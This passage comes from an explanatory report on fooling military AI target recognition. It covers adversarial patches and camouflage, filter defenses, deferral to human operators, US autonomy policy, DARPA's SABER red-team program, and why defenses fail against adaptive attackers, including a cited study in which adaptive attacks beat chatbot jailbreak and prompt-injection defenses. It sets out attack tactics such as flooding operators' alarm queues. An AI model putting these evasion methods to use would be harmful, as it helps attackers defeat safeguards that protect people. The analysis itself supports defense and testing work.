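|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 96.3 | 58.8 | 60.2 | 15.9 | 4.7 |
| Adversarial training only | 96.0 | 55.5 | 9.6 | 29.1 | 39.6 |
| NAPGuard and adversarial training | 96.1 | 82.1 | 36.8 | 27.6 | 41.3 |
| Filter and adversarial training | 96.1 | 88.0 | 62.0 | 70.1 | 54.6 |

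The combination works because a pattern bold enough to fool the adversarially trained detector tends to have strong detail, which the filter can find. Fainter patterns can pass the filter but tend to be too weak to fool the detector. AP against the patch on a board varied with the filter's threshold. It was 88 at the best setting, 71 at the lowest, which presumably blurs too much of the ordinary scene, and 81 at the highest, which lets more of the patch through. The full defense takes about two and a half times as long per image as the detector alone.

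Zhang, Chang and colleagues go further and argue that an attacker who evades the filter can make only faint changes. Their proof shows that faint changes produce weak detail, but to support their claim they would have to prove the converse, that weak detail can come only from faint changes. For example, a plain panel painted a completely different colour changes every pixel a great deal but has detail only at its edges. The defense also did worst against camouflage clothes, whose limited colours keep the detail weak, and army vehicles are already painted in that kind of pattern.

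The attacks in the new study may have been weaker than those in the October 2025 study. A detector with adversarial training alone scored 29 and 40 against the new study's two kinds of clothes, compared with 5.97 in the earlier study, where the pattern didn't have to repeat or resemble camouflage. Differences in how the two detectors were trained could explain some of the gap. The new study did not include the earlier pattern.

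Its physical test was even easier. The researchers ran the defense on videos of older printed clothes whose patterns were computed to fool undefended detectors, and AP was 100 for both kinds. But adversarial training alone scored 99 and 100 on the same videos, so we can learn almost nothing about the filter from this test. A fair physical test would use printed clothes with patterns computed to fool the complete defense.

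## What happens when the machine hands a doubtful case to a person?

If no filter or alarm settles every case, a developer can let the model leave some undecided. In selective prediction, the model answers when its confidence is high enough and otherwise defers, passing the case to a person without an answer. The developer chooses the confidence threshold, and raising it leads to fewer mistakes but more deferrals. In an invented example, a model labels 1,000 objects and gets 110 wrong.

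| Lowest confidence for an answer | Answered | Wrong answers | Error rate | Deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 110 | 11.0% | 0 |
| 0.7 | 850 | 50 | 5.9% | 150 |
| 0.9 | 600 | 12 | 2.0% | 400 |

The best threshold depends on what a mistake costs and on how good the person is. Let *p* be the probability that the model's label is right, *C* the cost of acting on a wrong label, *c* the cost of asking a person, and *h* the share of cases the person gets wrong. Acting on the label costs (1 − *p*)*C* on average, and asking costs *c* + *hC*. The model should therefore defer when

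$$1-p > \frac{c}{C} + h$$

If a mistake is 100 times as bad as asking the operator a question, and the operator errs in 5% of cases, the model should defer whenever *p* is below 94%. That threshold drops to 79% if the operator is tired and errs in 20% of cases.

In Rainey and colleagues' radar tests, 96 of the 432 images that their most accurate network flagged had wrong labels, so an operator who made no mistakes would correct one label for every four or five images examined. That seems worth the effort. But those were ordinary errors, and deception creates two further problems for the method. First, the formula requires the true *p*, while the system has only the model's confidence, which an attacker may have raised. Second, a pattern that hides a truck leaves no box on the screen, so the system has no doubtful case to pass to the operator.

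Developers can partly fix the second problem by also sending a person the low-confidence boxes that the detector would normally drop. In the ARMOR tests, for example, the ordinary detector's average confidence in patched cars was still well above zero. This also means that reviewers have a longer queue of cases to check.

### Ask, look again, switch sensors or break off

Asking an operator brings in knowledge that the model lacks, such as where friendly units are or what the same field looked like yesterday. But it requires a working radio link and an operator with time to answer.

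A second look from a new angle needs neither. It works well against a pattern that depends on the viewpoint, and a closer approach exposed the inflatable T-72 tanks described earlier. However, the drone uses more battery and spends longer within range of enemy fire. A second sensor helps if it measures something the deception doesn't imitate, but a small drone may have to call in another aircraft to get one.

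Breaking off is the safest choice for anyone who might be hit by mistake. Whether it helps the attacking side depends on the deception. It saves a missile if the object is a decoy, but spares a real target if the object is a truck in strange paint. A reconnaissance drone can come back later, but a one-way attack drone that is low on battery probably can't.

### Two hundred alarms for ten deceptions

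Suppose a system makes 10,000 detections, of which 10 are deceptive. An alarm catches 95% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. On average, it catches 9.5 deceptions and wrongly flags about 200 of the 9,990 genuine detections. The operator gets about 209 alarms, and fewer than one in 20 points to an actual deception.

| Honest detections wrongly flagged | Alarms | Share that are real |
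|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,009 | 0.9% |
| 2% | 209 | 4.5% |
| 0.5% | 59 | 16% |
| 0.1% | 19 | 49% |

Catching all 10 deceptions instead of 9.5 would barely change these shares, so a developer should usually reduce false alarms first. Some defenses raise far more false alarms than any row of the table. HiCert, the certified defense that warned about 48.6% of correctly labelled clean images, would raise nearly 4,900 alarms here.

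Checking 209 alarms at a minute each takes about three and a half hours. An operator who dismissed all of them unread would be right 95% of the time, and experience would seem to confirm the habit. This is the main danger to trust, because the habit does no harm until a dismissed alarm leads to a serious loss. A simple automatic check before the operator sees the alarms would help a lot. If it cleared nine in ten false alarms and no real ones, the operator would get about 30 alarms, a third of them real.

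The shares of true and false alarms also depend on how often the enemy uses deception. If 500 of the 10,000 detections were deceptive, the same alarm would be right 71% of the time. Operators who had learned to ignore it in peacetime exercises would have to unlearn the habit quickly.

### What people see that models miss

Handing over the case helps only if the person can see what the model missed. A small experiment in *IAP* (2025) suggests that this depends heavily on how the adversarial patch is designed. The 28 participants had a background in machine learning, and most knew about adversarial examples. Each looked at 20 pairs of images, which showed the same image with and without a patch. They could pick one as altered, or answer that both looked clean or both looked altered. They picked out an ordinary computed patch 94.5% of the time, but a patch that the researchers had designed to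 be hard to see only 4.2% of the time.

Both figures probably overstate how well an operator would do, because the participants were looking for patches and had the clean image beside the altered one. But a pattern faint enough for them to miss might not survive paint, dust and distance. Most patterns that have worked outdoors have been conspicuous, and an operator should easily recognize a zebra-striped truck.

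Decoys are designed to fool people as well as machines, and some have fooled drone crews. A person is therefore much more likely to catch a pattern computed to fool the machine than a good decoy, though no public experiment on decoys seems to have measured the difference.

Even an operator who could recognise the truck may defer to the machine. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when it is wrong, and algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject it when it is right. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) and *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measure both in a military task, using almost the same design. The later paper compares the US Military Academy with the general public. Participants identify an aircraft on their own, get a recommendation from a supposed team member, and then keep or change their answer. The team member is either an AI or a human analyst,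 confident or unconfident, and right or wrong. The later experiment has ten such scenarios, and in its control condition participants learn that their team can't be reached.

Because the advice varies in only these ways, the researchers can separate the effect of a machine's advice from the effect of advice in general. But the participants commit to an answer before they see any advice, while an operator at an alarm desk who receives a flagged image would normally see the machine's box and label at once. Suppose an operator would recognise 90% of painted trucks unaided, but accepts the machine's "no truck" without thinking in 40% of cases. The operator then finds only 54% of the trucks. Hiding the machine's label until the operator has answered might prevent some of these misses, but would add a few seconds per image.

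A person is also a poor check on information that they and the machine both rely on. Early in the Iran war, the US mistakenly struck a girls' school that was labelled as a military facility, reportedly because the data were out of date, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The mistake didn't require anyone to deceive a model, and an operator who checked the same records would have found the same wrong label.

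### Flooding the queue

An enemy who knows that doubtful cases go to a person can create doubtful cases without having to fool anything. In Xie and colleagues' tests, an ordinary umbrella set off one alarm about two-thirds of the time.

Suppose the operators in the example can check 300 alarms a day, more than the 209 in the queue. The enemy then leaves 600 odd but harmless objects in view, which trigger the alarm as often as the umbrella did. The queue grows to about 609, so the operators can check only about half of it, and about half of the real deceptions that the alarm caught go unexamined. Raising the threshold shortens the queue but lets more real deceptions through.

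Sorting the queue is probably a better answer. Ten alarms from one field can go to one person as a single case. Alarms that would change a decision in the next minute need to come before those about objects that nobody plans to strike. A sudden jump in alarms from one area is also useful intelligence, since someone presumably caused it deliberately.

### When there is nobody to ask

Most drones today need an operator. *Defining Autonomy*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the radio link as their critical weakness because jamming, terrain, distance or the curvature of the Earth can cut it. A typical strike by one small piloted drone in Ukraine already takes three to six people, so units have few people free to review alerts. Onboard target recognition is now routine there, and one of its attractions is that a drone can carry on after the link fails. The software therefore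 matters most when it can't refer doubtful cases to an operator.

Speed causes the same problem even when the link is perfect. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers about 28 metres a second. If it recognises a truck at 300 metres, the operator has less than 11 seconds to look, decide and reply. A missile flying at 250 metres a second that recognises its target a kilometre away leaves the operator four seconds.

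Someone then has to choose the default before launch, and the enemy can exploit either choice. If the weapon breaks off its attack whenever the target is uncertain and contact is lost, the enemy can protect a truck with unusual paint and a jammer. If it carries on, it may hit a decoy or, worse, civilians. Commanders can limit the damage by choosing where and when to use the weapon. Carrying on is easier to justify during a one-hour window over a trench line with no civilians than on a road into a town.

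### What US policy requires

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09, sets the American rules. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. Tests of both kinds must give sufficient confidence that the weapon will work "against adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". The directive's definition of failure names jamming, spoofing and decoys, so a test that leaves out deception would not meet the standard.

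Under the fallback rule, a weapon must complete its engagement within a time, an area and other limits that fit the intentions of its commander and operator. If it can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing". These are two of the four fallbacks above, but doubt about an image triggers them only if someone has made confidence one of the limits. A decoy that fooled the weapon completely would not lower its confidence. Breaking off is also not always right under the directive, because minimizing failures does not mean never engaging targets.

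Two further terms affect retraining. Testers must confirm that developers can rapidly reprogram the software on new data. But an autonomous weapon that needed senior approval needs it again, both before development and before fielding, if the expected enemy countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers them. The second requirement can delay the rapid updates that the first is meant to ensure. Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, point out that testing a model can take longer than its developer needs to build the next version. They suggest placing legal and operational advisers inside the companies so that review happens during development.

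The directive leaves out much of this subject. It exempts unarmed drones, such as a reconnaissance drone that misses a painted truck. Semi-autonomous weapons must meet the testing standard but don't need the senior review. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive doesn't bind the CIA, which has played an active role in armed drone strikes. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the senior review for urgent military need, though a recent law requires the department to notify Congress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

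The directive requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that this need not mean manual control of the weapon. A commander's decision about where and when to launch may be enough, even if nobody sees the target before the strike. A defense official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop", but the text doesn't require that.

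Allied policies use similarly flexible words. Britain's policy of November 2024 calls for "appropriate human oversight", and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care" with clear human responsibility, as quoted by The Cove, an Australian Army website. These phrases establish that a person answers for the result, but they give developers no guidance on what a drone should do when its link drops, which the American fallback rule at least begins to address.

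The American text may soon change. On June 5, 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3, and yearly reviews after that. The 2023 version still seems to be current, since Wood and Hamilton, writing on September 23, described its review process as in force and mentioned no replacement. A Senate defense bill would write some of the 2023 version's testing rules into law.

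In October 2026, a congressional watchdog reported that Pentagon AI projects don't always closely follow the department's own AI guidelines, according to *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (Eisner, 2026). The projects the watchdog surveyed included weapons for target recognition and for seeing through camouflage.

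## What can friendly red teams show that laboratory tests cannot?

Directive 3000.09 requires the Pentagon to test weapons against adaptive adversaries, but in most published experiments the attackers had a copy of the model and chose the exact image it received. An enemy has to steal the model or attack without it, and has to put a pattern in the right place before the drone arrives. Mud or glare may then stop the pattern from working. An AI red team, a friendly group that plays the enemy and attacks an AI system to find its weaknesses, can attempt the whole task under field conditions.

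In March 2025, DARPA announced Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), a program to build such a team. According to DARPA's web page *SABER*, nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings, so the security risks of battlefield AI "remain largely unknown".

Suppose a patch hides a truck from a drone 80% of the time if the enemy has the drone's model, and 20% of the time if not. If the enemy has a 30% chance of getting the model, the patch works 38% of the time (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 20%). If dirt and bad angles ruin half of those successes, the rate falls to 19%. A laboratory can measure how often the patch works with and without the model, but estimating the enemy's chance of getting the model requires somebody to try to steal it.

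Laboratory results can also make an enemy look too weak. Lieutenant Colonel Nathaniel Bastian, SABER's manager, said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that "there are more areas of vulnerability than just the model", such as sensors, data links and the stored data that developers use for retraining. An enemy can also combine methods, for example by hacking a computer to copy the model and using the copy to design a patch. Bastian said in DARPA's *Sharpening AI warfighting advantage on the battlefield* (2025) that DARPA had not fully explored such combinations. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) similarly argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testing of generative AI concentrates on flaws in individual models and overlooks the systems and people around them.

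### Who attacks what

SABER has three technical teams. The first is made up of contractors, most of whom develop attack methods, while one combines the methods into a toolkit. The second, the blue team, is made up of developers who lend their existing vehicles and drones for testing. The third, a government team drawn from national laboratories, research centres and government experts, runs the exercises, carries out the attacks and measures the damage. The contractors and the government team form the AI red team.

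Friendly red teams can use physical methods, such as patches, and adversarial AI, meaning attacks computed against a model. They can also use cyber methods to break into computers, and electronic warfare to interfere with sensors through the electromagnetic spectrum.

SABER's red team has to attack through the AI, whatever method it uses. In the call for proposals, Bastian allows the team to alter a vehicle's sensor data so that the vehicle steers wrongly, but not to take over the steering directly. This rule keeps SABER from repeating ordinary cybersecurity tests. It also means SABER measures only the risk that comes from using AI, even though an enemy would take over the steering directly if that were easier.

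The red team gets no passwords, hidden entry points or copy of the model in advance. However, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025), the team will receive general information about each system, and the experiments will include several levels of access, from white-box to "hidden-box", which apparently means that the team can't even query the model.

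Varying how much access the red team has to the model could produce some of SABER's most useful results. If an attack stops a vehicle in nine runs out of ten with full access but only one in ten without it, keeping the model secret is worth a lot of effort. If the attack works nine times out of ten either way, secrecy helps little and the developers have to change the vehicle.

### Two exercises

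The first exercise uses a ground vehicle that drives itself across rough terrain to a goal. The red team tries to lower the vehicle's average speed by interfering with the software that interprets its surroundings. The vehicle will probably carry daylight and thermal cameras, satellite navigation, LiDAR and radar, and DARPA expects the red team to consider several of these sensors at once.

In the second exercise, the red team tries to make helicopter-style drones fail in reconnaissance or strike missions. These drones will probably have only a daylight camera and perhaps a thermal one. This exercise should be more relevant to painted trucks and decoys than the first, which mainly tests driving.

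Each exercise lasts nine months and contains four experiments of about a week each, in months one, three, six and nine. In month one, the government team uses only existing tools, to set a baseline. It starts using the contractors' new methods in month three.

Several features of the plan are rare in academic tests. The systems come with equipment for retraining their models, so the red team can try to corrupt the training data, although DARPA does not guarantee that the blue team will train on it. The experimenters will vary how easy the attacks are to notice. They will also score attacks by their effect on the decisions of the person supervising the machine, as well as on the software.

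### A score for attacks

DARPA measures the red team with a score called AI Red Team Effectiveness (ARTE):

$$\text{ARTE} = \frac{1}{\theta_P P + \theta_T T + \theta_C C}$$

Here *P* is the system's performance under attack divided by its performance without one, so a lower *P* means a stronger attack. If an attack slows a vehicle from an average of 20 kilometres an hour to 10, *P* is 0.5. *T* is the time needed to create and deliver the attack, and *C* is its cost, both rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The three *θ* values are weights that add up to 1 and reflect how much each factor matters in the situation.

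The table compares two invented attacks and, for reference, doing nothing at all.

| Attack | *P* | *T* | *C* | ARTE, equal weights | ARTE, 60% of the weight on *P* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong but slow | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| Weaker, quick and cheap | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| None | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3.0 | 1.7 |

With equal weights, the weaker attack ranks higher because it is quicker and cheaper. That ranking can be right, because a pattern that takes a month to prepare is no use against a drone that arrives tomorrow, and an attack that any unit can afford may do more harm over a whole war than a stronger one that few can afford.

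But with equal weights, doing nothing also scores higher than an attack that halves the vehicle's speed. The same flaw inflates the score of any very cheap attack that barely works. Putting more weight on *P* corrects this, as the last column shows, and Bastian lets each exercise set its own weights. He also describes the score as a way to find a range of worthwhile trade-offs, not a single best attack. Readers of SABER's results would therefore need the separate values of *P*, *T* and *C*, along with the weights.

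DARPA aims to raise the score above the baseline by 10% in month three, 20% in month six and 40% in month nine. For the first attack in the table, a 40% rise would take the score from 2.7 to 3.8. The red team could achieve this by cutting time and cost by slightly more than half, without slowing the vehicle any further.

The goal therefore measures how fast the red team improves, not how safe the vehicle is. If the blue team repaired a weakness between two experiments, the vehicle would be safer but the score would probably fall. Scores from the two exercises will also not be comparable, because the weights may change and DARPA will not decide how to rescale time and cost until after each baseline experiment.

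### Contracts and schedule

DARPA planned to start work in early November 2025, but the first two known contracts began on February 1, 2026, and run for two years. Lockheed Martin's is worth up to $4,699,075 and drew 51 bids, according to *HR001126CE029* (2026), an entry in HigherGov's database of government contracts. BAE Systems' is worth up to $3,888,370, according to another entry, *HR001126CE030* (2026). In May, Kitware (2026), a software company, announced a two-year, $4 million contract to develop physical attacks, with Scientific Systems Company on its team. The three contracts total about $12.6 million, and there may be others.

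If DARPA counts its 24 months from February and keeps to the published plan, the ground exercise runs from June 2026 to February 2027 and the drone exercise from March to November 2027. On that schedule, three of the eight experiments would have taken place by the end of November 2026. DARPA does not appear to have published any results from them.

Detailed results may never appear, because SABER is a Secret program, participants in the exercises need security clearances, and DARPA has to approve any publication. The secrecy is reasonable, since a list of working attacks on American drones would help an enemy more than anyone else. But it also prevents outside researchers from checking whether the attacks were strong, and such checks have exposed many weak tests in the open literature. DARPA could publish how much the results differed between levels of access without naming the systems or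 describing the attacks.

### How much a week of trials can prove

Field trials are slow and expensive, so there will be few. Suppose a drone completes 16 of 20 missions without an attack and 10 of 20 under attack. Its success rate has dropped by 30 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval for the true drop is about 2 to 58 points. With 100 missions of each kind and the same success rates, the interval would be about 17 to 43 points.

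The number of conditions makes this worse. If a team can do 80 runs with attacks in a week, and it tries five attacks at four levels of access, each combination gets four runs, before anyone varies the weather or the time of day. Testers can partly get around this by using simulation and recorded sensor data to choose a few attacks for most of the field runs. They still need some field runs for the other attacks, because the patch arrangement that worked best on Woo and Lee's computer was not the best outdoors.

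Red teams are much better at finding weaknesses than at showing that a system has none. An attack that fails in all 20 runs could still work up to 14% of the time, at 95% confidence, and the team may never have tried an attack that would succeed.

If red teams find no weaknesses, how reassuring that is depends on how inventive they are. HigherGov estimates that Lockheed Martin's contract pays for about 11 full-time staff and BAE Systems' for about nine. An enemy army has thousands of crews with a strong personal interest in not being seen, and they can keep trying for years. DARPA heavily emphasizes new and varied attacks, which should help, but it excludes techniques classified above Secret, and a capable enemy may well have methods that it guards just as closely.

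Bastian hopes SABER will produce a software agent that takes information about a system and recommends attacks. Such an agent would make red teaming cheaper and more consistent, and a small test office could use it without a large staff of specialists. But if the agent mainly chooses from a library of known attacks, it will have the same weakness as any fixed set of tests.

### Who will run the tests?

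SABER is supposed to give other military testers a method they can use. In March 2025, Bastian said that besides tools, they lacked a range where they could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks on AI, procedures for planning such attacks, and rules for certifying AI red teams. Cybersecurity testers already have an established sequence. They first look for weaknesses with the system's developers and later attack it as an enemy would. SABER is meant to provide a model for doing the same with AI.

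Other military organizations are buying AI tests. The Pentagon's JATIC program supplies software to testers, and the Marine Corps' training command has ordered $500,000 of AI assurance testing from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, according to Govly's *Johns Hopkins Univ Awarded Delivery Order for AI Assurance Testing* (2026). The order runs until February 2027, so any findings are probably still to come.

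DARPA named the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) as one of the future users of SABER's work. Congress created the office in 1983 to check independently whether weapons work in realistic conditions. On May 27, 2025, about two months after DARPA named it, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). He said a review had found redundant and non-essential work that slowed weapons delivery, and he estimated savings of $300 million a year.

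The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The table shows GAO's count of authorized civilian posts.

| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
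| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

Sources differ on how many civilians the office had before it lost staff. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives GAO's figure as 126 civilian positions, 106 of them filled, while Military Times reported 82 civilians on the staff. By any of these counts, the office lost more than half of its civilians at first and has since regained some posts.

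The recovery is uneven, which matters for AI. The cyber assessment group, probably the closest to red teaming, is almost back to its old size. But ground vehicles and drones would presumably fall to the land and air groups, which together had 11 posts in January 2026, down from 33 before the cuts. Staff also told GAO that they had to oversee programs in fields they did not know well. Breaking Defense reported that the gaps in expertise included electronic warfare, one of the four methods in SABER.

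The office also oversees fewer programs, down from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. Part of that drop was harmless because some programs had ended or merged, but in other cases the office decided that oversight was no longer needed. GAO found that the reorganization had streamlined some processes, but that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle.

New drones with AI may get the least attention. The Pentagon's faster purchasing route, the "middle tier of acquisition", skips some of the usual steps. In fiscal 2024, DOT&E received $10.6 million to expand its oversight of these purchases, according to Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). By February 2026, it was overseeing only 15 of about 110 such efforts. A program outside DOT&E's oversight can still be tested by its own service, but those testers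 are less independent of the people who want the weapon.

In a letter to Hegseth in August 2026, Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the order had also ended contractor support from the Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit research centre that manages the Pentagon's raw test data. DOT&E staff had no access to the data for about two months. The office added that all of DOT&E's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by July 31. Warren's office is a critic of the policy, but these points rest on GAO's audit and a website that anyone could check. The reports describe how major weapons performed in realistic tests, so they were one of the few places where the public might have learned that an AI-enabled weapon was easy to fool.

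### From a finding to a repair

The weaknesses a red team reports still have to be fixed. DARPA states that SABER "is not interested in defense" and that making the blue team's systems more robust is outside its scope, although the red team will share what it learns. In its announcement, Kitware promises techniques to protect against attacks, but the work it describes is attacking and evaluating. The separation makes some sense, since a team that also had to repair the system might go easy on it. But somebody else then has to pay for the repair, carry it out and ask for a new test.

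Whether a weakness gets fixed often depends on when it is found. A developer who hears about it while the design is still open can add a sensor or collect different training images. After the army has bought a thousand drones, the same finding may lead only to a software update, or to nothing. In December 2025, GAO recommended that the Pentagon revise its policies to involve testers from the start and to test repeatedly during development. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. By August 2026, it had not addressed any of them, according to Senator Warren's office.

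Some weaknesses may have no good repair, because the available defenses reduce accuracy too much or fail against the next pattern. Knowing about them can still help the people who fly the drone. If a red team shows that a pattern hides trucks only from low angles, or only from the daylight camera, a commander can order a steeper approach or wait for a drone with a thermal camera. But the unit must receive the result in a form it can use, and a pilot may not be cleared to read a Secret test report.

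## Why is robustness against an adaptive attacker still unsolved?

A developer trying to fix a weakness that a red team found has few defenses with a good record to choose from. Researchers have published defenses against adversarial examples for more than ten years, but most of those that other researchers examined closely have failed against attacks designed for them.

### More than thirty broken defenses

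*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* covers nine defenses from a leading machine-learning conference in 2018, all claimed to resist white-box attacks. Seven relied on gradient masking. Adaptive attacks completely defeated six of these, cutting their accuracy to between 0 and 9%, and partly defeated the seventh. The other two defenses used adversarial training. The better one kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, and the results did not contradict its developers' claims.

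Developers tested almost no defenses against adaptive attacks in 2017, but a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, according to *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Adaptive attacks still broke all thirteen defenses in that study. Developers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defense without adjusting it to their own. The successful attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried, often because a complicated defense depended on only one or two of its parts.

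These counts are more convincing than a list of easy targets would be, because the 2018 study covered every accepted paper of its kind and the 2020 study reports on all the defenses its researchers initially selected. By March 2025, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) had counted over thirty peer-reviewed defenses that later analysis had shown to be ineffective.

The newest study to break many defenses at once, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), concerns language models. It tested 12 defenses meant to stop people from talking a chatbot into harmful answers or hiding instructions in the text it reads. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defenses. These defenses have little in common with a truck detector, but their developers made the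 same mistake in testing them. The nearest recent equivalent for images is the October 2025 clothing study, in which one set of printed clothes beat each of nine defenses more than half the time.

### The attacker moves second

A defender usually has to commit first, which helps the attacker. Suppose a defender can install either filter A, which stops only striped patterns, or filter B, which stops only dotted ones. If the defender chooses first, the enemy wins by painting its truck with the other pattern. The defender would win if the enemy had to paint first.

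More generally, let *V*(*d*, *a*) be a detector's accuracy with defense *d* under attack *a*. Then

$$\max_d \min_a V(d,a) \;\le\; \min_a \max_d V(d,a)$$

The defender commits first on the left side, and the attacker commits first on the right. This theorem holds for any set of defenses and attacks, but it proves only that moving second is never worse than moving first.

In the laboratory, the attacker always acts after the defender. In a war, that order may be reversed if a truck crew's paint has to last for weeks and the opposing army can photograph it, retrain its model and load the model onto its drones within days.

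Moving second can't fully explain the attacker's advantage. Attackers also move second in cryptography, yet many ciphers have survived decades of attempts to break them. Moving second helps only if a successful attack exists, so we still need to explain why one nearly always exists against image models.

### Nobody can list every possible change

Adversarial training and certificates both need a list of permitted changes, such as "no pixel changes by more than 8/255", but an enemy can make changes outside that list. Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*. They retrained a common classifier on photographs, half of them overlaid with a translucent geometric pattern. The protection carried over to patterns with new shapes but not new colours. Six people shown such images named the object correctly more than 93% of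 the time, even with the boldest pattern.

The usual list of changes a classifier must withstand can also include some that make the object unrecognisable. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) showed people some of the CIFAR-10 images with which a standard attack had fooled their best classifier. They estimate that about 10% of all attacked images no longer fit their original label. For example, people no longer saw the horse in one image. Researchers want robustness to any change that leaves the object recognisable, but nobody has defined those changes mathematically.

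This argument about definitions is not a theorem, but the evidence for it is strong. However, it can't be the main explanation for the failures, because models also do badly against changes that are on the list. The best CIFAR-10 classifier still gets a quarter of the images wrong when an attacker can change each colour value by at most 8/255, the limit researchers have been training such models for since 2018.

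### Room for error in high dimensions

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) propose a geometric explanation as a hypothesis in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A simplified version of their toy model illustrates the idea.

A CIFAR-10 photograph consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1, three for each of its 1,024 pixels. Between two completely random images, the squared difference averages 1/6 for each number, so the squared distance averages 3,072 / 6 = 512. Now suppose a network calls some image a truck, and keeps calling it a truck however far the image moves in *d* of the 3,072 possible directions. The nearest "truck" to a random image can match that image exactly in those *d* directions, so only the other directions add to the distance:

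$$\mathbb{E}[\text{distance}^2] \approx \frac{3072-d}{6}$$

The nearest "truck" is about 22.6 away if *d* is 20, but only 1.4 away if *d* is 3,060. An attack that changes every number by 8/255 moves the image by 1.7, so it could reach a "truck" in the second case but not in the first.

Both values of *d* come from measurements. Real photographs of one class vary in roughly 10 to 20 independent directions, depending on the measure. Images that an undefended network labels with more than 90% confidence vary in about 3,060 such directions. Most of those images look like noise to a person.

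The derivation holds for infinite regions, but real regions are finite. When Salvatore and colleagues limit the region's size, the squared distance falls only to about 50. This is a distance of about 7, four times what the attack can cover. The toy model therefore explains the trend better than it explains why attacks succeed.

The researchers then measured 18 networks and found, as they had predicted, that those with higher robust accuracy had fewer dimensions, though even the most robust had about 250. However, robust networks are typically only 60 to 70% confident when they are right, so a fixed 90% confidence threshold may pick out a smaller set of images for them regardless of geometry. The correlation also doesn't establish which causes which. A better test would be to train a network to have fewer dimensions and see whether it resists attacks, but none of the 18 was trained that way.

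### More data, and a price in accuracy

Robust learning may need more examples. When a model learns from few images, its weights contain many small errors. These mostly cancel on ordinary images, but an attacker can change every pixel so that the errors add up. In 2018, Schmidt and colleagues proved, for simple artificial data, that robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. That this explains the failures on real photographs is a conjecture. More data evidently helps, but it has not solved the problem. Bartoldson and colleagues trained their best classifier on 300 million computer-generated images, about 6,000 times as many as the original training set, and it reached only 74% accuracy under attack.

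Robustness may also conflict with accuracy. Suppose a model can use one strong clue that is right 90% of the time and that an attacker can't alter, and 101 weak clues that are each independently right 60% of the time. A majority vote of the weak clues is right about 98% of the time, so ordinary training will lead the model to rely on them. But if an attacker can alter each weak clue until it is right only 40% of the time, the vote is right about 2% of the time. A model that uses only the strong clue is right 90% of the time in both cases, so it is more robust but about eight points less accurate when there is no attack.

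*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) cites a 2019 analysis by Tsipras and colleagues as showing that the conflict is inherent. Their proof concerns artificial data with one strong feature and many weak ones that resemble these clues. It does not show that photographs of trucks have the same structure. People recognise objects accurately and resist most of these faint changes, so a system that does both is possible.

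Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained classifiers with ordinary models of the same or a similar design. The adversarially trained models had lower clean accuracy, by 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points on average, depending on the test. About half of the comparisons used models that were only similar in design. With exact matches only, the range was 4 to 14 points. Two adversarially trained models were each about 0.4 points more accurate than their ordinary counterparts.

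### Where the benchmarks stand

Bunzel's data come from *RobustBench*, the main public ranking of robust image classifiers. The table lists the most robust model in each of three categories and, for comparison, the best clean accuracy of any ordinary model. All accuracies are percentages.

| Images | Largest change per colour value | Robust accuracy | Clean accuracy | Best ordinary model, clean |
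|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10 classes) | 8/255 | 75.3 | 93.6 | 99.5 |
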